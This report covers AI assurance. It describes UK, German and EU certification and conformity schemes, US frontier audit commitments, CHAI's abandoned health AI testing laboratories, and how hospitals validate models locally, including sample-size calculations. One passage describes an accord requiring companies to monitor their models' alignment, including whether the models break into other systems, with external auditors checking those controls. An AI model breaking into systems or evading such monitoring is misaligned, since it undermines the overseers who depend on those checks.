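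Efforts to certify people started later, in June 2026, when the government-backed AI Assurance Consortium began work under BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. In its first year it is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A professional certificate would follow, probably for AI auditors first. techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says there is demand for assurance but not yet a profession that can deliver it credibly.

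### Schemes for AI products

Certifiers have begun offering AI assurance schemes before the profession has formed. Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI, which is the UK's national standards body and also sells assessments, launched schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management.

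For biometrics, the requirements come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes an evaluation of the developer's technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence. BSI says it is accredited for three types of system: those that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people by physical or behavioural traits. This scope is narrow, as the reply above recommends, but it still covers tasks of very different maturity, because a tester can establish whose face is in a picture far more easily than what that person feels.

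A language model's performance is harder to certify because "performance" has no single meaning for a system with thousands of uses. A buyer would need to know which tasks and model version the assessor tested, and what the pass mark was. An older BSI service, which audits algorithms and tests datasets, has a related difficulty with bias. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes that BSI uses ISO/IEC 24027 to standardise how it measures bias. That document describes ways to measure bias but sets no limit on how much is acceptable, so two assessors who measure the same amount can still disagree on whether the system should pass.

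Germany's TÜV organisations, best known for inspecting cars, plan to start their first joint certification programme for AI systems in 2027, with three kinds of test. They have piloted it with a software company, the Baden-Württemberg police and the firm CoPilot Pflege, according to *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026). The pilots are meant to inform the final criteria, which the organisations had not settled when they announced the launch.

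### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The EU AI Act specifies which high-risk systems need an outside assessor. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its purpose, or because it is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device. The outside assessor is called a notified body, meaning that an EU member state has designated it to check products against EU law. Accreditation helps an assessor prove its competence, but the state decides separately whether to designate it.

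| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, marking exams or credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | A notified body, or the developer if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

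An amendment in force since July 2026 set these dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Assessors had prepared for an earlier start. *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, a Biometric Update article about another testing company entering the market, still gives August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

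Most listed uses therefore need no outside assessor. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system will normally receive the developer's own declaration that the system complies. A buyer can check whether a notified body took part by looking for its identification number beside the CE mark.

Even for biometrics, the developer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has cited in its Official Journal as a way to comply. The need for outside assessors may therefore shrink as more standards appear. (There is an exception for police, immigration and asylum authorities: when a notified body would assess a biometric system meant for them, a public supervisor does the job instead.)

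A notified body for biometrics examines the developer's quality system and technical documents. It can ask for the training and test data, and it must run tests itself if the developer's tests do not satisfy it. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its certificate covers a specific product, but it may rest largely on tests that the developer ran.

The Act also has requirements that a general management certificate does not cover. Article 17 requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with specified elements. BSI (2026) compared these with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and found that neither matches the article as written. For example, Article 17 requires a developer to verify and validate each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements for the process and controls that an organisation may select. European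 experts led by BSI wrote a new standard, EN 18286, to fill the gap. It was still unpublished in July 2026 but has since come out, as SecurityBrief UK reported. A developer that follows it will be legally presumed to meet Article 17 only once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

### Audit duties in the United States

The United States has no comparable general scheme. Its newest audit commitments concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

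A later federal commitment has earlier deadlines but is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

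webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

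The external auditor therefore examines the company's controls. This is closer to a management audit than to a laboratory test, and an auditor could find that every control works as the company intended even though the controls were designed to do too little. The White House later used broader language. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, so even an auditor hired at the deadline could start work a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

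Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

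Desai has a commercial interest in rules that favour accredited auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and was one of the seven certifiers close to UKAS accreditation in 2025. Her description of the gap is still accurate, since the accord calls for independence without explaining it.

Current accreditation would fill only part of that gap. The UKAS programme covers certifying management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor can be very good at that without knowing how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Desai accepts much of this, writing that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Admitting only accredited auditors today could exclude some of the technical evaluators, but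 if no qualifications were required, each company could choose its own examiner.

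## The United States plan for shared health AI laboratories

Between 2023 and 2025, a group of US hospitals, technology companies and federal officials tried to set up a national network of laboratories that would test health AI and publish the results. The group gave up the plan in early 2025. A few months later, it certified its first testing provider, which had no models to test when it opened.

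### What the JAMA paper proposed

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) argued for the network in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, which the medical journal JAMA published online in December 2023. Two of the nine authors were federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, then the national coordinator for health IT. Another, Brian Anderson, became chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the non-profit that took on the plan.

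Those who proposed the laboratories thought that health care had plenty of guidance on AI but no means of applying it. Earlier research had found more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data, and studies of AI models used different criteria, which made the models hard to compare. The United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate a health AI model objectively or track its effects once hospitals were using it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024), the proposers also wanted rigorous testing for models that fall outside regulation, such as those that automate billing or scheduling.

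The laboratories could offer several levels of evaluation. For a sepsis model, a technical evaluation would measure accuracy and bias on the laboratory's records, and a further analysis would break the results down by patient group. A prospective study would examine how clinicians work with the alerts. The most ambitious level would be a simulation of the model's use in a hospital, given that hospital's policies and staffing. If the model raised thirty alerts a day on a ward whose nurses could answer ten, the simulation would have to treat the other twenty as unanswered.

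The authors also considered a public national registry of tested tools. They suggested that laboratories could help developers fix specific weaknesses such as bias. That would be useful, but a laboratory that helps repair a model and then retests it is partly judging its own work.

The JAMA paper discussed several alternatives: local laboratories, national laboratories run by the government, commercial laboratories, and support for developers to test locally. In a blog post, *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, Halamka and Cerrato (2024), one of whom co-wrote the paper, wrote that smaller hospital systems would be at a disadvantage if every health care provider had to build its own laboratory. They considered commercial laboratories run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". They also accepted that a national network could approve algorithms that fall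 short in practice if it ignored local needs and workflows. The JAMA paper proposed starting with a few laboratories trying different approaches.

### Why two of the authors also argued for local validation

Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both the JAMA paper and *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, which appeared a month earlier. The two papers seem to conflict, because a laboratory that runs a model on its own records is doing external validation.

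The two articles conflict less if the laboratory's report isn't treated as final. The earlier article objected mainly to treating one outside test as proof that a model is safe. The JAMA paper cited the need for local testing and continued monitoring as a reason for having a network instead of a single national organisation, and it called for reports that followed models over time and across the sites using them. A laboratory could compare products and look for bias once for all hospitals, and each hospital could then check the remaining candidates on its own patients.

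CHAI also wrote in *Building Trust in Health AI* that its laboratories would "complement local validation and monitoring". Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, promoted the laboratories in speeches but also said that anyone who wants to know whether an AI tool works must validate it in the situation where it is used, as Axios reported in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

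The network's design partly provided for local testing, since CHAI wanted each laboratory to hold data from its own part of the country. But regional data are only a rough guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital, since some models did not transfer even between hospitals in Toronto. The two papers are therefore compatible only if hospitals still run local tests after reading the laboratory's report, which many small hospitals can't do without help.

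### Thirty laboratories within a year

In March 2024 Anderson said he expected about 30 laboratories to be set up that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. They would publish report cards "in a registry for everyone to see", and he compared the effort to Consumer Reports, the US magazine that tests household products. But the magazine can buy a toaster in a shop and print whatever it finds, while a laboratory usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a hospital model. This difference later mattered because the developer can refuse or set conditions.

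By August, CHAI executives counted about 32 member organisations interested in becoming laboratories, and promised to announce the first two by the end of the year. In October CHAI published its certification plan. Laboratories would have to conform to the ISO/IEC 17025 standard for testing laboratories, follow FDA guidance on data from routine care, and publish their results. CHAI itself would certify them, though its members included AI developers and organisations that hoped to run laboratories.

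The same month, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and discussed questions the plan had not settled, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. They were unsure who the main customer would be, and therefore who should pay. Likely customers included developers preparing for FDA review and hospitals choosing a product. But many health algorithms come from large academic centres such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford, and it was unclear whether these centres would send a laboratory models they had built on their own data for their own patients.

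Participants also disagreed about how many kinds of AI a laboratory should test. One said health AI products differ as much as a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A laboratory that specialised in a single kind of imaging algorithm would probably not earn enough to stay open, while one that accepted everything would struggle to test anything in depth. Most rural hospitals can't check a vendor's claims themselves, so they had much to gain from published results. However, the results might not reflect rural patients if large health systems did most of the testing.

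In September 2024 Andrea Palm, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced that the administration would also launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson said at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

### The first certified provider

In May 2025, CHAI announced its first certified provider, the software company BeeKeeperAI. It would test models for chronic heart failure on patient data from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools had already assembled a master dataset. A developer would specify which parts it needed, and its model would run on them in a secure environment that protected both the patients' records and the developer's code. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum,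 said testing a simple model could be finished in a week or two.

The service could not test a model on a buyer's own patients, so a hospital that wanted such a test would have to arrange it separately, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. The article describes the test data as nationally representative, but records from two academic centres, even ones with diverse patients, are unlikely to represent the whole country. CHAI hoped that later providers would fill the gaps, but had no candidates in the Southwest, the Mountain West or the Pacific Northwest. In 2024, Anderson had cited the Navajo Nation, in the Southwest, when he explained why the network needed diverse data.

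BeeKeeperAI also had no models under test or in its pipeline. Blum said that some start-ups claim to have a finished product when they don't, while others have begun selling and another validation "could create waves for them". This is a serious problem for a voluntary laboratory, because a developer whose product already sells gains little from a good result and could lose customers after a bad one.

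CHAI had said seven months earlier that results would be public, but it now let developers decide whether and when to publish them. CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, which lists the criteria for certification, calls publication "optional" and requires the performance report to meet parameters that the developer has approved. Suppose twenty heart-failure models are tested and only the eight that do well publish their results. A hospital considering one of the other twelve cannot tell whether it failed or was never tested. The registry would help developers advertise good models, but it would not have given hospitals the early warning they needed about the first Epic sepsis model.

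The provider also had financial ties. Mount Sinai, which supplied part of the data, had invested in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI's rules required providers to disclose and minimise conflicts of interest, but did not prohibit such an arrangement.

### Why CHAI dropped the plan

CHAI had already turned away from the laboratories by the time BeeKeeperAI opened. Anderson later said the idea collapsed in early 2025, near the start of President Trump's second term. CHAI announced no change until June, and on 3 June he was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead". He said at the time that the change was mostly in the names.

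Anderson later said that CHAI had misjudged demand by assuming that doctors and nurses would be most interested in tests before purchase, when they cared more about monitoring after deployment. He recalled talking to one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and couldn't afford to do the same for many more. Mara Lederman of Signal1, a company that sells software for managing AI, described health systems whose processes were adequate for a pilot but would not work as they went from 50 tools to 100 and then 300.

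This is plausible, given how models drift. But the JAMA paper had included monitoring among the laboratories' services, so demand for monitoring could have been a reason to keep the network and begin with that service. The better argument for dropping the laboratories is that monitoring needs a continuous supply of data from each hospital, which software inside the hospital can get more easily than an outside laboratory can.

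The evidence about demand is also one-sided. A rich hospital can test products before it buys them, so its main worry was understandably the cost of what came afterwards. The laboratories were supposed to help rural clinics and community hospitals that could not run such tests, but Anderson says little about what those clinics and hospitals wanted. Lederman's company sells the monitoring that she says hospitals need.

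Intellectual property was another obstacle. Health systems and companies at the Las Vegas meeting feared exposing their work to a laboratory inside a competing institution. BeeKeeperAI's secure environment addressed this fear, yet it opened without any models to test. Developers may not have trusted the protection, but Blum's remarks suggest they had other reasons to stay away.

Money was also short. Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement in which founding health systems pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, and CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) puts its core staff at fewer than ten. That is a small organisation to certify and supervise 30 laboratories, none of which had an assured income. HHS encouraged the idea in a strategic plan published in January 2025, but said only that it might consider rules to support joint testing by public and private bodies.

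The political explanation relies mostly on timing. Republican lawmakers had opposed the laboratories since 2024, and the plan collapsed just as a Republican administration replaced the one that had promoted it. But Anderson says that CHAI's early meetings with the new administration went well. The harshest official attack came in October 2025, too late to have caused the decision, although the earlier hostility may have made the plan easier to abandon.

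An executive who worked closely with CHAI, speaking anonymously to Fierce Healthcare, faulted it for rushing to define what it would deliver before its members had agreed on a common goal. The timing supports this account, since CHAI was promising laboratories by the end of 2024 while its members were still asking who would use them.

Of these explanations, the lack of a committed customer has the most support. In October 2024, members could not agree on who the customer was, and when testing became available in May 2025, no developer was waiting for it. Intellectual property, money and politics probably all made it harder to find a customer, but the available accounts do not show how much each contributed.

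### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies come to dominate the regulator that is supposed to control them. At a House hearing in May 2024, the Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that CHAI showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that some of CHAI's leaders worked for the Mayo Clinic, which was using AI widely. Later that year she and three Republican colleagues wrote to Tripathi that they were troubled by "fee-based assurance labs which would be comprised of companies that compete", as Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They feared that large, established companies would gain an unfair advantage.

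In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, expanded on this charge in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that older technology companies and large hospital systems had built and funded CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the Biden administration had then given it "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups", an arrangement they called "regulatory outsourcing". They pointed out that government appointees sat on CHAI's board while HHS was planning outside audits of AI developers, with CHAI as a top candidate to do them. O'Neill also told Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to competitors for analysis.

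Anderson replied in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* that "CHAI has nothing to do with government regulation". Membership and testing were voluntary. He said that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 member organisations were start-ups, that start-ups outnumbered the big technology companies, and that no company had more than one seat in a working group. He thought start-ups joined because they wanted to know what their customers needed.

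CHAI was right that it had no regulatory power. The head of the FDA's medical device centre had told Congress in 2024 that neither the FDA nor CHAI worked for the other. Tazbaz and Tripathi, the two officials on CHAI's board, had no votes and left in July 2024. But a start-up could reasonably have expected the voluntary test to become hard to avoid. Large hospitals could refuse to buy products that had not passed it, and several large hospitals had helped to found CHAI. Officials had also co-written the original proposal, and HHS had discussed rules that might support it.

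Anderson's point about working groups doesn't fully answer the complaint about control either. Founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reported to CHAI's directors. Hospitals could have conflicts of interest too. John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform and a co-author of the JAMA paper, said in 2024 that Mayo's laboratory tested commercial algorithms and ones that Mayo had developed. A company whose product competed with a Mayo algorithm might not want Mayo to test that product, even if the laboratory's staff were honest.

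The critics had interests of their own. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the same charge of capture and complained that extra layers of review slowed innovation. Investors in start-ups benefit from fewer checks before sale, but she may still be right about large companies.

The charge concerns who owns and governs the laboratories, so a laboratory independent of every developer would largely avoid it. But the critics' other positions make such a laboratory hard to set up. The four lawmakers also wanted HHS to halt its work towards government testing, and O'Neill and Makary refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. That leaves mostly developers, hospitals and charities to provide the money, and a laboratory that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them.

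### CHAI and the laboratories since then

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after HHS attacked it, although Anderson says no hospitals or other care providers did. CHAI now mainly helps organisations manage the AI they use. Since June 2025 it has partnered with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Their joint guidance of September 2025 recommends local validation and monitoring, according to *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025), a notice from the American Hospital Association. The Joint Commission has since started a voluntary certification that, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers an organisation's governance of AI and not individual products, as Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* explains.

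In 2026 CHAI released playbooks on AI governance and on how to assess new tools before adopting them. It also launched a programme to help public health agencies use generative AI, for which OpenAI and Anthropic donated licences for up to 2,000 users, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).

The companies that CHAI once certified now belong to a partner programme that offers weaker assurance. In February 2026, CHAI told them to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. Partners now attest that they follow CHAI's recommended controls, then review those controls with CHAI. An announcement by one partner, Credo AI, recommends that organisations verify the controls themselves before deployment, and much of the checking has therefore returned to the adopter.

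Anderson said in December 2026 that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that AI tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The laboratories were meant to supply that proof, and he now hopes state programmes for supervised trials can help.

Some laboratories went ahead without a national network. UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, announced theirs in March 2024. Companies package their software to run inside the laboratory, where staff test it under extreme conditions and look for errors that could harm patients. The laboratory often uses records from the UMass Memorial hospitals, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Making sure AI works*. The laboratory's leaders built a database of millions of heart tracings from racially diverse patients for one tool, which predicts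 heart complications in pregnant women.

UMass Chan also tests how people use a product. Volunteers try to download and understand an app in a centre that normally trains medical staff through simulated cases, while researchers examine whether clinicians get enough information from the app to make a decision. This is close to the human testing that the JAMA paper proposed, although volunteers may behave differently from sick patients. The laboratory's leaders expected to concentrate on diagnostic tools, but within nine months they had shifted towards administrative ones, such as software that takes notes or schedules colonoscopies. Many such tools fall outside FDA review, so the laboratory's test may be the only outside check they get.

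The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are working on a smaller project, a laboratory for testing AI that predicts cardiovascular and related diseases. Its narrow scope avoids much of the difficulty of testing very different kinds of AI.

### What one failed network can show

CHAI's network provides almost no evidence on whether a central test predicts how a model will perform elsewhere. Finding out would require a laboratory to publish results for several models and hospitals to compare those results with their own. The network ended before anyone could do this on a useful scale. The studies of the Epic sepsis model remain much better evidence.

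The network's first provider offered secure testing, a ready dataset and control over publication, but no developers were waiting when it opened. This is weak evidence about incentives by itself, because a new service may need time to find customers. But Blum's explanation would apply to any voluntary laboratory, because a company with a product on sale always has something to lose from another test. European law requires some developers to use notified bodies, so those bodies don't depend on developers volunteering. A large group of hospitals could create similar pressure by refusing to buy untested models, although that would revive the complaint that established institutions control the market.

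CHAI also dropped mandatory publication of results before any developer had submitted a model, which removed much of the benefit to hospitals that were not paying for the test. Other laboratories that rely on developers to volunteer will be tempted to do the same, because developers may submit few models if every result is published. But if developers can choose which results to publish, most of the published results may be favourable.

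The UMass Chan laboratory shows that a medical school can run this kind of testing without a national network, at least on a small scale. It is less clear whether its reports can serve hospitals nationwide, because much of its data comes from one health system in central Massachusetts.

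## How an adopter validates a system locally, and who is able to

Without a national network of laboratories, a US hospital that wants to know how a model performs on its own patients usually has to run the test itself. The procedure is fairly well understood, but a hospital's ability to follow it depends largely on how many cases it sees and whether it has staff to review them.

### The procedure in order

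Suppose a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, is considering buying a sepsis warning model. The hospital first has to define what the model is for and what harm it wants to avoid. A model that alerts nurses on ordinary wards can do harm by missing sepsis or by raising so many false alarms that nurses stop responding.

How a prediction is used sometimes matters more than its accuracy. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined a scheduling tool that used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss an appointment. The software then double-booked those patients' slots, so if everyone came, each patient got less of the clinician's time. The health system chose to offer flexible appointment times, telehealth and help with transport or childcare instead, according to the Association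 of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Better predictions would have made the clashes rarer, but those that remained would still have affected the patients the tool flagged.

The hospital should also decide at this point what result would make it reject the model. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that grades prostate biopsies, recommends setting such criteria in advance and fitting them to the intended workflow.

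Next, the hospital assembles records that resemble those of the patients the model will be used on. Taking every adult admission over a period is safer than picking cases, because people tend to pick clear ones. The prostate study's test set had only four cancers of the lowest grade, so its results are little guide to how the software would perform at a clinic that mostly sees mild disease. The local test data should also be independent of the algorithm's development, according to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. A hospital that let the vendor tune the model on its past patients' records therefore has to test it on records from different patients.

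The hospital then runs the model silently on live data, with nobody acting on its output. Replaying old records is quicker, but it can make the model look better than it is if blood results are stamped with the time a nurse drew the sample instead of the time the result arrived. A silent run avoids this problem and tests the connection to the record system.

To score the silent run, the hospital needs a reference standard, meaning an accepted way to establish which patients had sepsis. This is often the most laborious step. Suppose the model catches 48 of the year's 60 cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other stays. It flags about 340 stays and leaves about 2,660 unflagged, including the 12 missed cases. If doctors review only the flagged charts, they learn the PPV but not the sensitivity, because the missed cases are all among the unflagged stays. A random sample of 200 unflagged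 charts would contain only about one missed case. The hospital therefore needs a quick way to narrow the search, such as reading every chart with a blood culture and several days of antibiotics. If this filter excludes some of the cases the model missed, the hospital will overestimate the model's sensitivity.

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggest that pathology results or follow-up scans can serve as the reference standard for imaging. They recommend breaking the validation results down by scanner, imaging protocol and care setting, as well as by patient characteristics such as age, sex and race.

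The hospital can use these results to set the alert threshold. It should choose the threshold on one part of its records and confirm it on another, because the value that looks best on any set of records does so partly by chance. Awais and Rehman distinguish between changing a threshold, which a hospital may be allowed to do depending on the product and its own rules, and retraining the model, which almost always requires the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review.

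A pilot on one or two wards comes next, and staff see the alerts for the first time. The hospital can measure how many alerts they answer, how quickly they answer, and how often they disagree with an alert. Some effects appear only at this stage. For example, a tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue may draw radiologists' attention away from scans it did not flag. Staff may also have to adjust their routines, as radiologists and technologists did when the order of tasks changed at the Swedish hospital described in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*.

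After the launch, the hospital monitors the model. Nobody can review every chart indefinitely, so Awais and Rehman suggest tracking the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them, and reviewing a sample of disagreements and safety incidents. The hospital should repeat the test after a software update or a change in equipment. It should also name someone in advance who can switch the model off.

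### How many cases a test needs

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the standard formula for the number of patients a test of sensitivity requires:

$$n = \frac{z^2 \times S(1-S)}{L^2 \times P}$$

Here $S$ is the expected sensitivity, $L$ is the acceptable margin of error on either side, $P$ is the prevalence, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Without $P$, the formula gives the number of true cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 cases. Dividing by a prevalence of 2% gives about 12,300 patients.

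| Margin of error | True cases needed | Patients at 2% prevalence | Time at 3,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | about 3,100 | about 1 year |
| 5 points | 246 | about 12,300 | about 4 years |
| 3 points | 683 | about 34,100 | about 11 years |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. The formula is an approximation, and some published tables give slightly larger numbers. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, for example, lists 264 cases for the 5-point margin.

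Other measures also need many cases. A common rule is to use at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it to estimate the AUROC, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Our hospital would need 20 months to see 100 cases of sepsis and more than three years to see 200. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider these rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the model's predictions are spread. They simulated 100 validation studies of a COVID-19 model that was perfectly calibrated by design. Each study had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across studies. A hospital that ran only one such study could easily have rejected a perfectly calibrated model.

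A hospital may already hold four years of records, in which case it may not have to wait to collect them. But the older records reflect earlier patients and care, and someone still has to establish which patients had sepsis.

False alarms are much quicker to measure, because nearly every patient is a non-case. If the specificity is around 90%, one month's 250 admissions are enough to estimate it to within 4 percentage points. The number of alerts per day is available even sooner and needs no chart review. A small hospital can therefore learn within weeks whether its nurses can handle the alerts, but it needs at least a year to estimate even roughly how many cases the model misses.

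Subgroups are harder still to check. A group with a fifth of the sepsis cases would have 12 in a year, which gives a margin of about 23 points, and the margin would still be about 11 points after four years. At a hospital of this size, a subgroup check can detect a large failure but not a moderate one.

Local tests are often small. *Advancing homebrew AI in diagnostic practice* describes guidance from the College of American Pathologists that sets a minimum of 60 slide images for validating an algorithm. If half of those 60 slides show cancer, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The Swedish hospital reviewed between 100 and 1,000 of its own cases, according to one of its radiologists, and only some of those would have shown disease.

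A small test can still be worth running. At Michigan, the first Epic model caught 33% of sepsis cases. If a hospital expected 80% and measured 33% on 60 cases, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the hospital would know that something was badly wrong. A year of data is enough to detect a failure that large, but not to choose between two decent products.

### Pooling cases with similar hospitals

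Four hospitals of this size would together see about 240 cases of sepsis a year, so they could reach the 5-point margin in one year instead of four. Bielick and colleagues suggest this kind of pooling for conditions too rare for one institution to study.

The pooled figure is useful to each hospital only if the model works about equally well at all four. Suppose its true sensitivity is 90% at two of them and 70% at the others. The pooled result would be close to 80%, with a narrow margin of error, but it would be about ten points off at every hospital. The hospitals could check for such differences by comparing their separate results, but with 60 cases each, two hospitals with the same true sensitivity could differ by as much as 14 points by chance. They would probably notice a true gap of 20 points but could easily miss one of 10.

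The hospitals therefore have to judge how similar they are on other grounds, such as patient mix and laboratory equipment. They also have to use the same model version, threshold and definition of sepsis. Hospitals within one health system may already share much of this. Independent hospitals have more to gain from pooling, but would have to negotiate it.

Where pooling isn't possible, Bielick and colleagues suggest relying on regional or national results with the uncertainty clearly stated, or limiting the model to common conditions that others have validated well. They also question whether hospitals that cannot evaluate AI safely should use it. Excluding these hospitals would protect patients from bad models, but it would also deny good models to hospitals that may have few specialists. Whether that is the right policy depends on how good care is without the model. They also propose that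 vendors supply ready-made validation tools and that governments fund shared support. A vendor's tool would save a small hospital much work, but the vendor would then choose the counting method.

### What hospitals report doing

The most cited figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Between March and August, 2,547 hospitals (58%) responded to the survey. Of these, 2,425 gave usable answers about predictive models, and 65% of that group used such models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of the users had evaluated their models on their own data for accuracy and 44% for bias. Bielick and colleagues describe all 2,425 hospitals as users, but the evaluation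 percentages apply to a smaller group of about 1,700.

Local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had developed their own models. Nong and colleagues think the last link exists because building and testing models take similar skills. Hospitals were less likely to evaluate models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models used for inpatients. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use models at all. Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which developers may have designed for very different patients.

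The 2024 survey suggests that the divide between independent hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems was growing. Among hospitals in systems, the share that had checked most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024. Among independent hospitals, it was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, also analysed the 2024 survey. Of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, 66% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had checked most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after deployment. About a third did none of these things for most of their models.

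Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reported a much higher figure from a 2026 survey by KLAS Research, a health IT research firm, and a centre at UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh. In that survey, 92% of organisations said they evaluated outside AI tools before deployment. The surveys differ mostly in what they count.

| Survey | What counts as evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital association, 2023 | Checking most or all predictive models on the hospital's own data | 61% for accuracy, 44% for bias |
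| Hospital association, 2023 | Checking at least a few of them | 80% for accuracy, 73% for bias |
| Hospital association, 2024, in Everson and colleagues | Checking most or all of them | 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias |
| KLAS and UPMC, 2026 | Any evaluation of an outside tool before deployment | 92% |

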